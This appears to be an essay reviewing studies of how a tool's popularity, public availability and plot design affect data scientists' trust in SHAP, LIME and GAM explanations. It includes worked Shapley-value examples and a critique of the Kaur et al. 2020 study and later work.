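# How a Tool's Popularity, Public Availability and Attractive Plots Affect Trust in Its Explanations

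## What it means to trust an explanation, and how to test what causes it

An explanation tool is software that shows, usually in plots, why a model gave an output. Data scientists use these tools to look for faults in models meant for fields such as healthcare and finance. Many models are too complicated to follow by hand, which is why the tools exist and also why most users cannot check whether an explanation is right. Users may instead judge an explanation by how many people use the tool, whether its code is public, and how good its plots look. These are authority cues, signs of a tool's standing that are not themselves evidence about a particular explanation.

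In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed a data scientist who did not fully understand the values plotted by the explanation tool SHAP but accepted the plot, remarking that SHAP was "a pretty popular tool". Specialists do similar things. In *Healthy skepticism in AI*, Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026) admit that the first author's research group adopted a model for finding cells in images without checking its validation. They explain that the model did a job the group needed and did it reasonably well, and they do not mention popularity as a reason. A user's remark about popularity therefore does not show whether popularity caused the trust or whether the trust was a mistake. Answering either question takes an experiment and some knowledge of what the tools compute.

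### SHAP, LIME and GAMs

SHAP divides a single prediction among the input features, which are columns of data such as age or occupation. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule for dividing it from cooperative game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint gain among the players who produced it. The rule adds features one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages those changes over every possible order.

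Suppose a model outputs 0.30 with neither feature A nor feature B, 0.50 with A alone, 0.40 with B alone and 0.80 with both. The features can be added in two orders.

| Order of entry | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| B, then A | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The starting value and the two credits add up to the prediction: 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.80. For any number of features, the credit to feature *i* is

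$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the full set of features, *S* is a set of features that have already entered, and *f(S)* is the output with only those features known. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features it is always one half.

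Lundberg and Lee showed that only this division meets all three of the following conditions. The credits must add up to the prediction, an absent feature must get no credit, and a feature's credit must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. This supports using SHAP, but it doesn't guarantee that a reader will understand the result. In the example, A alone adds 0.20 and B alone adds 0.10. The remaining 0.20 appears only when both are present, and SHAP splits it evenly. A bar chart with bars of 0.30 and 0.20 is correct, but it doesn't show that 0.10 of each bar depends on both features being present.

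The computation also involves shortcuts. Most models cannot run with a feature left blank, so SHAP averages the output over values the missing feature might take. A common simplification treats the features as independent, but when they are correlated, the average includes combinations that hardly ever occur. The number of feature sets also doubles with each new feature and passes a million at twenty, so general-purpose versions use a sample. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that the sampling error can make the plotted values unfaithful to the true Shapley values. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) notes that a fast exact method exists for models built from decision trees. Whether a particular SHAP plot is right therefore depends on the model, the data and the version of the method, and none of these can be learned from a download count.

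LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), also explains one prediction at a time. It makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words from a text, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear model to the outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues require the explanation to be locally faithful, meaning that it matches how the model behaves near that input, but concede that no faithful linear explanation may exist if the model is highly nonlinear even there.

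A generalised additive model (GAM) needs no separate explainer because it adds up one curve per feature, and plotting those curves shows the model itself. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes a public package whose GAMs predict about as well as more opaque methods on several datasets. An accurately drawn GAM plot is necessarily faithful to the model, but a reader can still misread it, and the model can have learned something false from bad data.

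### What the user trusts

In these experiments, trust means willingness to accept and act on something one has not checked. That could be the plot, the tool that drew it, the model being explained or the data used to train the model, and a sensible person may trust one of these and not another. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of unseen posts right. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The right response was to believe the plot, distrust the classifier and re-examine the data.

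The example also shows that survey questions about whether something is "reasonable" can be ambiguous. Kaur and colleagues asked separately about trust in the tool, confidence that the explanations were reasonable and confidence that the model was reasonable, which is more careful than most studies. But a faithful plot of a bad model looks unreasonable, so participants who give a low rating may be judging the model correctly or the plot mistakenly. An unfaithful plot can also make the same model look fine.

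In *Vistrust*, Elhamdadi, Stefkovics and colleagues (2023) also distinguish trust in the data from trust in the visualisation, and divide each into cognitive trust, based on judgements of accuracy or clarity, and affective trust, based on feeling. They point out that the same feature can produce either kind. One viewer may trust a clear layout because it helps them understand the data, and another because they like it.

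### Ratings and behaviour

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask a single question, such as how much the respondent trusts a graph on a scale from 1 to 7. Elhamdadi, Gaba and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Measure Trust in Visual Data Communication?*, argue that researchers who ask this question seldom define trust, so each respondent interprets it slightly differently. They also argue that two people with the same degree of trust may pick different numbers.

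The usual longer instrument is the Trust in Automation questionnaire, which Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) set out in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, a report for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Respondents rate twelve statements from 1 to 7, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system". According to the expert review in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), Jian and colleagues tested single words during development and did not report how they turned them into statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, found that the original version skews towards positive ratings, and counted at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered. Such a skew matters less when comparing two groups who fill in the same form than when claiming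 that a group's trust is high.

The best evidence for the questionnaire comes from *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025), in which 270 people read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that performed either well or badly. Scores were higher for the systems that performed well, with a Cohen's d of 1.6 to 1.9. (Cohen's d is the difference between two group means divided by their standard deviation; researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.) So scores do reflect accuracy when people know about it. But participants in that study read how well the system worked, whereas users of an explanation tool have to notice faults themselves.

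Studies of popularity have a more specific problem. Researchers can reword the trust items to be about the explanation instead of the system, as *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) does, but one of the resulting items is "I am familiar with the explanation". Someone who has come across a famous tool before will score it higher on that item than an obscure tool, even if they trust both equally. Part of the measured effect of popularity on trust would then just be familiarity with the tool.

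Behavioural measures avoid some of this. An experimenter can record how often people change their own answer to match a model's, how far they revise a belief after seeing a graph, or how much money they bet on what it shows. Switching is more informative than agreement, since someone who agrees with the model may have reached the same answer independently. Bets are also ambiguous, because someone betting on a visualisation is also betting on the data underneath, as Elhamdadi and colleagues observe in *Vistrust*.

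People's trust ratings don't always match their behaviour. In one experiment that Elhamdadi and colleagues reviewed in 2022, people chose a map to guide a fire engine in a hypothetical emergency, and they did not always choose the maps they rated as trustworthy. *Quality Without Usefulness* cites a 2026 study by Spillner and colleagues in which self-reported trust also diverged from reliance. A cue may therefore raise ratings by half a point without changing anyone's decision. Many of the experiments on cues collected only ratings, so they cannot show whether the cues affect behaviour.

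More trust is not always better, because people can trust something more than its accuracy warrants, which is called over-trust. Trust is calibrated when it is higher for accurate things and lower for inaccurate ones. To measure calibration or over-trust, researchers need an independent record of accuracy to compare with the trust scores. Without one, they can tell that trust rose but not whether it rose too far. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) compares lay users' trust in an AI system that detects skin cancer, and their estimates of its accuracy, with its actual performance.

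### Why a cue might raise trust

Popularity may work through social proof, the habit of treating what many other people do as a guide to what is correct. Good looks may work through the halo effect, in which one attractive quality affects how people judge unrelated ones, so that a viewer who finds a graph beautiful also judges it more accurate. Ease of processing is a third possible cause, since people tend to favour whatever they take in without effort. Elhamdadi and colleagues report that people placed more trust in graphs without heavy grid lines, both in ratings and in games played for money. They also note, from earlier psychology, that people discount the feeling of ease when they can see another reason for it.

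The remaining explanation is that a user with limited time and knowledge may be making a fair inference. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, call this bounded rationality and compare the user to a diner who orders the most popular dish on a delivery app instead of studying the whole menu. The diner is satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough, and whether the meal turns out well depends on how good the rule of thumb is.

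Their experiment suggests that it often turns out badly in machine learning. Among 119 practitioners, those with ready-made plots from SHAP or a GAM spent a fifth as long on a data-analysis task as a control group without such tools, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Some of the time saved must be coding that the control group had to do itself, but that does not easily explain the lower accuracy. The experiment did not test the effect of popularity, so the result concerns having explanations at all. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) draws on an experiment with a similar result, in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without weighing its content.

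These accounts make different predictions that an experiment could test. If users treat popularity as evidence, they should stop relying on it once they learn that the experimenter invented the download count, and rely on it less once they have checked the plot for themselves. A halo effect should persist more in both cases. According to Elhamdadi and colleagues, telling people about the halo effect does not reduce it.

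### How much a cue is worth

Cue validity is how well a cue actually predicts accuracy, and it determines how much trust the cue can justify. Suppose that half of 100 tools are popular and, for simplicity, that each tool is either faithful or not. If 60% of the popular tools and 40% of the unpopular ones are faithful, there are 30 faithful tools in the first group and 20 in the second, or 50 in all. A user who knows nothing about a tool should therefore assume a 50% chance that it is faithful, and should raise that to 60% on learning that the tool is popular. Staying at 50% would ignore useful information, while jumping to 90% would be over-trust by 30 percentage points.

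The same calculation in odds shows how strong a cue must be to justify 90% confidence that a tool is faithful. Popularity is 1.5 times as common among the faithful tools (30 of 50) as among the unfaithful ones (20 of 50), so it multiplies the odds of faithfulness by 1.5, from 1:1 to 3:2. Reaching 90% would take a factor of 9. If a tool is popular, public and has attractive plots, and each cue separately multiplies the odds by 1.5, the odds reach only about 3.4 to 1, or 77%. Even that figure assumes the cues are independent, although a public release probably helps make a package popular.

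Popularity is also weak evidence if most users adopted a tool because others had. A million downloads then provide little more evidence than the judgement of the few users who examined how the tool works.

Direct evidence of faithfulness should make users rely less on a cue such as popularity. Suppose a popular tool has a 60% chance of being faithful and an unpopular one has a 40% chance. Both then pass a check that faithful tools pass 95% of the time and unfaithful ones pass 10% of the time. Their chances of being faithful rise to about 93% and 86%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to about 7. A user who still strongly prefers the popular tool is no longer reasonably inferring faithfulness from popularity.

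All these percentages are invented. Real ones would be hard to obtain, because the same tool can be faithful for one model and not for another.

### Varying the cue and the accuracy separately

An experiment that shows people a plain plot and an attractive one, both correct, can establish that looks affect trust, but not that they mislead. To test whether looks mislead, the experimenter must also vary accuracy independently of looks, which gives four versions of the plot: plain and faithful, plain and unfaithful, attractive and faithful, and attractive and unfaithful. The experimenter randomly assigns each participant one version, and the participant rates their trust in it from 1 to 7. Here are three sets of invented average ratings.

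| Outcome | Plain, faithful | Plain, unfaithful | Attractive, faithful | Attractive, unfaithful | Cue effect | Accuracy effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks and accuracy both count | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Blind to accuracy | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Good looks hide the error | 5.0 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The cue effect is the average rating of the two attractive versions minus that of the two plain ones. The accuracy effect is the average rating of the two faithful versions minus that of the two unfaithful ones. When people respond to both looks and accuracy, they rate attractive plots one point higher than plain ones and unfaithful plots two points lower than faithful ones. When accuracy doesn't affect their ratings, they still rate attractive plots one point higher, but they rate faithful and unfaithful plots the same. A study that used only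 faithful plots would find a difference of 1.0 between attractive and plain plots in both cases, so its results could not show whether accuracy affected people's ratings.

When attractive plots keep people from noticing an error, the averages are misleading. An average accuracy effect of 1.0 suggests that people are moderately alert to errors, but accuracy changes trust by 2.0 with plain plots and not at all with attractive ones. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it is the result that would most directly justify worry about attractive explanations.

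A study may find no difference in ratings between correct and incorrect explanations even when people are sensitive to accuracy. With 50 people in each of two groups, the margin of error on Cohen's d is about ±0.4, so the study can miss a small effect. The test also requires an error that participants could have spotted. If nothing in the plot reveals the error, equal ratings show that the plot can't be checked and are little evidence about the participants themselves.

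Participants can reasonably let a cue such as popularity affect their trust, because popular tools may well be somewhat better outside the experiment. This is true even though the experimenter assigns the cue at random, so it doesn't predict quality within the experiment. Researchers therefore need to test whether the cue affects trust more than its validity justifies. Attractiveness is harder to test because a redesign that makes a plot more attractive may also make it easier to read and so easier to check. Varying the download count beside an identical plot is a cleaner manipulation.

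Published studies often vary the quality of what people see but not the standing of its source. *Trust Me on This* (2026) varied the explanations people saw for a better and a worse answer from a system that looks up documents before it writes, and found that trust did not always follow quality. Kaur and colleagues' 2020 survey of 197 data scientists varied both the tool, SHAP or a GAM, and whether its plots were correct or deliberately scrambled. The survey can show whether data scientists notice a wrong plot, but both tools were public and widely used, so its only evidence on popularity is what users said.

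## Data scientists using two public interpretability tools (2020)

The remark about SHAP's popularity comes from a study in which Kaur and colleagues asked whether explanation tools help data scientists catch ordinary problems in data and models. They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about the problems they faced at work, watched eleven people use a tool on a dataset with such problems built in, and then surveyed 197 people online. A few of the eleven mentioned popularity while they worked, though the study did not set out to test it.

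### Six problems, two tools

In interviews of about 40 minutes each, the researchers identified six recurring problems. They built these problems into sessions based on the Adult Income dataset, a public extract from the 1994 US census. Each row describes one person, and the model predicts whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year.

| Problem | How it appeared in the session | Noticed by |
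|---|---|---|
| Missing values filled in badly | Age set to 38, the average, for 10% of people earning over $50,000 | 4 of 11 |
| Data that has gone out of date | A question about whether a model of 1994 incomes would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." as separate kinds of job | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education present twice, as a category and as a number | 3 of 11 |
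| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours cut into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
| Too few cases to debug from | A request to improve the model after looking at 20 of its mistakes | 8 of 11 |

Each participant received a printed tutorial and a notebook containing the altered data, a trained model and one explanation tool. Six randomly chosen participants used the GAM from the public package InterpretML. The other five used SHAP, which explained a model built from many small decision trees. The two models were about equally accurate, at 90.7% and 90.4% on unseen data. The researchers would have preferred one model for both tools, but computing SHAP values for the GAM was not feasible. Any difference between the groups could therefore come from the model as well as the tool.

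Kaur and colleagues report that participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, although the counts in the table add up to 29, or 2.6 per participant. The average slightly overstates how well they did, because two of the problems were easier to notice. Asking whether a 1994 model would work today almost gives the problem away, and most people could see that 20 mistakes were too few to learn from. Participants had to spot the other four problems in the plots or the data, and they did so 11 times out of a possible 44, even though any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing counted as noticing.

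### The spike at age 38

The fault in the age column imitates a common shortcut, filling in missing ages with the average age. This does limited harm if the missing ages are spread evenly, but the researchers changed ages only among high earners.

Suppose, for example, that the data contains 11,000 high earners, and that 300 of the 1,000 people aged 38 are high earners. Setting the age of a tenth of all high earners to 38 adds about 1,100 people to that age group. The share of high earners in the group jumps from 30% to 67% (1,400 of 2,100), while the shares at 37 and 39 fall slightly. A model that fits the data closely will learn this jump, and its plot for age will have a spike at 38.

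Four participants questioned the spike. A GAM user who accepted it said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The researchers present this as misuse of the tool. Under their scoring rule, "not sure why" might have counted as noticing the problem, but they do not report how they scored the remark.

A SHAP user checked more thoroughly, running several tests on the data. A comparison of averages matched SHAP's result for age, so this person concluded "All's good!" and gave confidence ratings of 7 out of 7. But the comparison used the same altered ages as the model, so its result would have matched SHAP's even though the ages were wrong.

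The plots correctly showed that the model treated the age of 38 as a sign of high income. Participants were right to believe the plots as a description of the model, but wrong to accept the pattern as a fact about people's incomes. So they over-trusted the data and the model, whereas Kaur and colleagues write in their abstract that data scientists over-trust the tools. The difference matters because wide use of SHAP could be good evidence that its code computes what it should, without being evidence about the ages in this dataset.

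In *Sensible AI*, Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) later suggested why people explain such oddities away. They borrow the organisational theorist Karl Weick's idea that people look for an account good enough to let them get on with their work, and seldom look further for the correct one. That fits the SHAP user, who was satisfied once a test and the plot agreed. The paper is theoretical and does not test the idea.

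### Confidence was high, but measured trust was not

Participants rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0. Their confidence averaged below 5 on only one question, the request to improve the model after seeing 20 mistakes, and their doubt there was justified.

Each participant also rated their trust in the explanation tool twice, using Jian and colleagues' questionnaire. The average was 3.70 before the main questions and 3.90 after. With eleven people, this rise could easily be chance, and the researchers make no claim about it. Participants had also explored the tool on their own before the first rating, so that rating doesn't show how much they trusted the tool before using it.

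The evidence of over-trust comes from what participants said and the faults they missed, not from these scores. Both scores are just below 4, the midpoint of the questionnaire's seven-point scale, so they don't indicate that participants trusted the tools a great deal, let alone too much.

### Did popularity and availability cause the trust?

Kaur and colleagues write that several participants trusted the tools without fully understanding them because the tools were public and widely used. They quote two participants from the SHAP group. The one who concluded "All's good!" guessed that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". The other, who had not fully grasped SHAP values, called the tool popular and supposed that "they were showing SHAP values for a reason". "They" could have meant SHAP's developers or the researchers who had put the plots in the notebook.

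The researchers quote no GAM user on either point, although they conclude that public availability led to over-trust with both tools. One GAM user gave a different reason for trusting the tool, saying that nothing else they had worked with showed models in this way and that this transparency "makes me trust it more".

Two other participants under-used the tools. One, working with the GAM, complained, "This is not an explanation system. It's a visualization." The other, working with SHAP, could not see how it calculated its values, wanted to go back and check every answer, and came to doubt that SHAP was an interpretability tool. This participant also noticed that different plots had different axis ranges, which many others missed.

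Kaur and colleagues chose the two tools partly because they were public and popular, so both sceptics were using a tool just as public and popular as everyone else's. Popularity alone therefore cannot explain why some participants trusted their tool and others did not. It may still have raised everyone's trust, but the sessions could not show whether it did.

The study's setting could also explain the participants' deference. The researchers supplied the tool, wrote the tutorial and asked questions that people could answer only by using the plots. A sensible participant would assume that the tool worked, and might have deferred just as much to software nobody had heard of. The six GAM users may also have trusted the tool because it was their employer's product. The researchers recruited all eleven participants through an internal mailing list at a company they do not name. It may have been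 Microsoft, where five of the six researchers worked. Microsoft's web page on the study by Kaur and colleagues credits Microsoft Research with the algorithm behind InterpretML's GAM.

The remarks themselves are also hard to weigh. People don't always know why they trusted something, so those who cite popularity may be justifying their trust afterwards, and popularity may have influenced participants who never mentioned it. I think the two quotations are good evidence that some data scientists regard popularity and availability as respectable reasons for accepting a plot, but very little evidence of how much these cues change anyone's trust.

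*Understanding Data Scientists’ use of Explainability and Interpretability tools* (Baghele, 2021), a master's thesis written at Delft University of Technology and the bank ING, repeated the sessions with ten data scientists, who used the same two tools on credit data. Baghele planted an equivalent fault by giving 10% of the good borrowers the average value of one feature, and nine of the ten participants noticed the resulting spike. None of the participants cited the tool's popularity. Their average trust score was 4.33 before the session and 4.18 after, and they rated their willingness to deploy the model at only 2.85 out of 7.

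Participants who noticed a fault did not always doubt the explanation. One GAM user called the jump interesting, wondered why it was there, and still gave the top rating for both understanding the explanation and finding it reasonable. Baghele also asked participants to think aloud and speak their answers, which may have brought out passing observations they would not have bothered to type.

The lack of any mention of popularity is only weak evidence against the earlier claim. If two in eleven data scientists would normally mention it, ten sessions would still include no mention about 13% of the time.

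Later accounts also state the claim more strongly. Baghele describes the 2020 study as finding a positive correlation between a tool's popularity and participants' confidence that it was trustworthy. The 2020 researchers calculated no such correlation and did not measure popularity. In *Sensible AI*, Kaur and colleagues themselves write that access to explanation tools often leads to over-trust in models, although their 2020 conclusion reported only that there were cases of this.

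### The survey with rearranged feature names

The survey used the same data, models and tools, but respondents saw ready-made plots and could not explore the data themselves. Kaur and colleagues recruited through company mailing lists and social media, and kept 197 of 253 responses after removing gibberish and copied answers. They randomly assigned each respondent to see either GAM or SHAP plots, in either a normal or a manipulated version. Each of the four groups had 46 to 51 people.

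The researchers made the manipulated plots by rearranging the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important, and vice versa. For example, if education mattered most to the model and native country least, the longest bar would be labeled "native country". They did this to both the overall rankings and the explanations of single predictions.

The normal plots therefore represented a faulty model accurately, while the manipulated plots misrepresented the same model. No group saw a sound model or worked without plots.

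Respondents who saw manipulated plots were less confident that the model was reasonable. The group averages and the test statistic support this for both tools. The statistic implies a Cohen's d of about 0.7 if the comparison included all 197 people, but the printed degrees of freedom (1 and 101) fit only about 105 people, which would make d about 1.0. The researchers do not explain the discrepancy. They specified 40 comparisons in advance and did not correct for their number, but this result would remain significant after a correction.

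The manipulation had no detectable effect on the other outcomes:

- confidence that the explanations were reasonable
- suspicions about the data, the model or the tool, which few respondents expressed in any group
- ratings of whether the model was ready to deploy.

Kaur and colleagues find the drop in confidence reassuring, since it means that people paid attention to what the plots showed. But respondents blamed the model, which was the same in both conditions, when only the plots had changed. Anyone who thought less of the model because of a false plot must have believed the plot, at least in part. If respondents had recognized that the plots were false, their confidence in the explanations should have fallen too. A bar chart with the wrong labels looks like any other bar chart, though, and respondents had little to judge the plots by except their own expectations about what affects income.

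### Do the plots matter merely by being there?

The researchers infer from the drop in confidence that "it is not the mere existence of visualizations that matters". Yet they conclude the paper by saying that the existence of visualisations led to cases of over-trust. The two statements are compatible if the presence of plots raises trust and their content then raises or lowers it. The survey could test only the effect of content, because every respondent saw plots.

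Measuring the effect of simply having an explanation requires a comparison group that gets no explanation or an empty one. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) used an empty one, which they called a "placebo explanation", in a large experiment on feature attributions. In their 2024 experiment, Kaur and colleagues included a group without explanation tools and planted the same fault at age 38. That group answered 59% of the questions correctly, compared with 44% for people given GAM plots and 42% for people given SHAP plots. It was also more cautious about using the model in the real world. These results better support the idea that the mere presence of ready-made plots can mislead people.

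The deployment ratings are weaker evidence of trust in the plots than they seem. In the 2020 survey, 18.3% of respondents gave the model a low rating and 14.2% a neutral one. The remaining two-thirds or so thought it ready to deploy, which is worrying for a model of 1994 incomes with planted faults. But Kaur and colleagues report that most of these people relied on intuition from earlier work instead of considering the explanations carefully. One respondent said the performance figures looked good and that, in their experience, such figures justified trying the model out.

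Other respondents did rely on the plots and made up stories to fit them, even when the plots had been manipulated. One reasoned that the model was right to predict that widowed people earn more, because they are more likely to inherit. Another, who saw manipulated plots, thought a combination of education, marriage, race and private-sector work made "actual sense" as a sign of high income.

### Few people could say what the plots measured

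The survey also asked respondents what the axes of each plot represented. One axis always showed a score, labelled "Score" for the GAM and "SHAP value" for SHAP. For a single prediction, the score is the feature's contribution to the model's output in log-odds, so a score of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds that the person is a high earner. In the overall ranking, the bar shows the average size of a feature's contributions, whether positive or negative.

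| Description of the score axis | Single prediction | Curve for one feature | Overall ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Wrong or no understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

Many of those who got it wrong thought the score was the model's prediction or the person's actual income category. The percentages probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. Near the end of a 44-minute survey, someone who typed "SHAP value" may have known more than they wrote, and Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that they found it hard to tell a general understanding of the plots from a deeper understanding of the scores. It is also unclear how many people the percentages are based on, since no whole number of people out of 197 rounds to 1.9%. Even so, only about one in five respondents gave an accurate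 or partly accurate account of the easiest plot.

People had some idea of how well they were reading the plots. Their confidence in understanding them had a correlation of 0.49 with their accuracy on four multiple-choice questions, such as which feature ranked third. But in Kaur and colleagues' 2024 experiment, where the questions were about the data and the model, people who were more confident in their answers tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.25). People may be able to tell whether they have read a chart correctly without knowing whether to believe what it implies.

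GAM users read their plots more accurately than SHAP users, felt more confident that they understood them and reported less mental effort. They also lost more confidence in the model when the plots were manipulated. The researchers count this in favour of GAMs. Three of them, Nori, Jenkins and Rich Caruana, had helped create InterpretML, and the comparison also involved two different models, so it would be worth having an independent group repeat it.

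### Experience helped only a little

Kaur and colleagues report that people with more experience of machine learning were less confident that the explanations and the model were reasonable. They call both relationships strong, but the correlations are weak by most standards, at −0.17 for the explanations and −0.27 for the model. Experience accounts for about 3% of the variation in the first rating and 7% in the second. A small p-value is evidence that a correlation isn't zero, not that it is large. With 197 people, the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.30 to −0.03. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance.

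Individual answers show how weak the relationship was. A respondent with two months' experience worried about the spike for people in their late thirties, because the model didn't account for them getting older, while one with four years' experience saw no warning signs in manipulated plots.

When the researchers controlled for other factors, respondents with more experience did give lower deployment ratings, as did those who read the plots more accurately. Respondents who were more confident that the explanations were reasonable gave higher ratings, with each extra point of confidence associated with a 0.37-point rise in readiness to deploy. Both opinions came from the same survey, so this doesn't establish that the explanations persuaded anyone. Respondents may have approved of the explanations because they already liked the model.

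Later work gives little reason to expect that experience protects people. Kaur and colleagues (2024) found that experienced practitioners still settled for merely plausible answers, although those who had spent more hours with explanation tools were slightly less likely to choose the wrong answer that a glance at the plot suggested. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) found that experts were warier of SHAP than novices but answered no more questions correctly.

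## Novices and experts reading the same tool's plots (2026)

Naqvi and colleagues gave 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists the same notebook, which contained Titanic passenger records, a model that predicted who survived, and ready-made SHAP plots of that model. Participants explored it while thinking aloud, using SHAP, their own code or both. They then answered ten multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7. Sessions lasted a little over an hour and ended with an interview.

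| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.9% | 74.2% |
| Average confidence (1–7) | 5.95 | 6.1 |
| Share of session spent on the SHAP tutorial | 12.1% | 8.7% |
| Share of session spent on the SHAP plots | 31.6% | 32.1% |

### Why the scores settle little

The novices' lead is small. The percentages correspond to 89 correct answers in each group, out of 110 for the novices and 120 for the experts. Scores within each group had standard deviations of about 17 points, so the margin of error on the difference is about 15 points either way. The true gap could be anything from 8 points in the experts' favour to 21 in the novices'. If it really is about 7 points (a Cohen's d of 0.4), a study would need roughly 100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. Naqvi and colleagues stopped recruiting once the sessions had stopped producing new themes, which is normal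 for interview research but leaves too few people for comparing averages.

The novice and expert labels are also unreliable. The plan was to classify people by a 31-question test of AI literacy, with 67% as the threshold for an expert, and to overrule the test in rare cases where the interview suggested otherwise. But in the published list of participants, 8 of the 23 labels don't match the test scores. Seven novices scored above the threshold, one of them as high as the best expert, and one expert scored 45%.

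The interviews may well have been a better guide to expertise than the test scores. In an earlier round of recruitment, which the researchers abandoned, people with high scores turned out to know little and to be using generative AI during the sessions. But if the labels rest partly on how people described their work, it is less surprising that experts and novices went on to describe their work differently. Two quotations also don't match the participant list. The paper attributes a question about how SHAP calculates its values to experts, but the person who asked it is listed as a novice. It also says novices called the complex plots "noisy", when the person who used that word is listed as an expert.

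Even a reliable lead would not show that novices were better calibrated. Calibrated people are less confident when they are wrong, and group averages can't show whether they are. Suppose two people each get eight of ten questions right. One rates their confidence at 6 for every answer, while the other gives 7 to the right answers and 2 to the wrong ones. Both average 6, but only the second was less confident in the wrong answers.

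The study also had no false plots. Many of the questions asked what a plot showed, such as which feature mattered most or what the colours meant, so a participant who believed everything SHAP displayed could do very well. Naqvi and colleagues attribute the novices' score to their reading every plot closely and remembering the details, but novices who did so might still have missed a wrong plot.

### How novices came to trust SHAP and experts to doubt it

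Novices treated SHAP as ground truth. They explained their answers by pointing to a plot and seldom checked it against the data. One participant recalled a plot as showing that men were more likely to survive the Titanic, when in fact women were, and was satisfied because the plot of a single prediction seemed to agree. The participant may have misspoken, but was still checking one SHAP plot against another, which cannot reveal an error that affects both.

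Naqvi and colleagues think that novices relied on SHAP because they had no established method of their own to compare it with. They do not list popularity as a reason, although they chose SHAP partly because it is widely used and openly available. The experts, who were more familiar with such tools, doubted SHAP despite its popularity.

Experts usually started from a hypothesis about the data and used SHAP to check it. When the two disagreed, they tended to trust their own methods over SHAP. Their main complaint was that they could not see how SHAP calculated its numbers. One could not tell whether a value of −0.86 was a slope (it is a contribution). Another would have preferred to plot the passengers' ages, which would describe the passengers but not show how the model uses age.

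Several experts also blamed SHAP for faults in the data or the model. They noticed that some results seemed to depend on a few unusual passengers, a sign that the model had overfitted, or learned quirks of its training data, and took this as another reason to ignore SHAP. Only two experts saw that the plots had helped them find such a problem. In the 2020 survey, people had made the opposite mistake, losing confidence in the model because of plots that the researchers had scrambled.

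Expertise can therefore lead to under-use, which is also a failure of calibration. An expert who dismisses a faithful plot because it looks wrong misses the warning it contained. Both groups spent about a third of the session on the SHAP plots, but the experts gave less weight to what they saw.

### Different plots appealed to different readers

Novices liked bar plots, which have one bar per feature, and found the denser displays "cluttered" and "hazy". Experts called the bar plots "too simplistic" and preferred the denser displays. These included dependence plots, which have a dot for every passenger and show how a feature's SHAP value changes with the feature's value, and a table of similar passengers showing what small changes would reverse a prediction.

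The experts had good reason to prefer dependence plots. A dependence plot can show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction and whether its effect depends on another feature, which a bar of average importance cannot. But it uses the same SHAP values as the bars, so it does not address the experts' complaint that they could not see the calculation. Experts also said that dense plots let them reach their own conclusions. That sense of independence may have appealed to them in itself, just as simplicity appealed to the novices.

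If novices trust the simple version more and experts trust the dense version more, an experiment on attractive explanations that averages over both groups could show no effect of appearance. Naqvi and colleagues did not measure trust in each plot separately, however, and people may prefer a plot without trusting it more.

The study concludes that SHAP's polished plots prompt scrutiny in experts and misplaced trust in novices. But no participants saw an unpolished version, so the polish may not have contributed to either reaction.

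### What affected trust at a Dutch bank

Baghele also found under-use in sessions at ING, where the nine participants who gave their experience averaged 56 months in machine learning. Three participants took a plot at face value, which Baghele called misuse, and five failed to use the tool fully, which Baghele called disuse.

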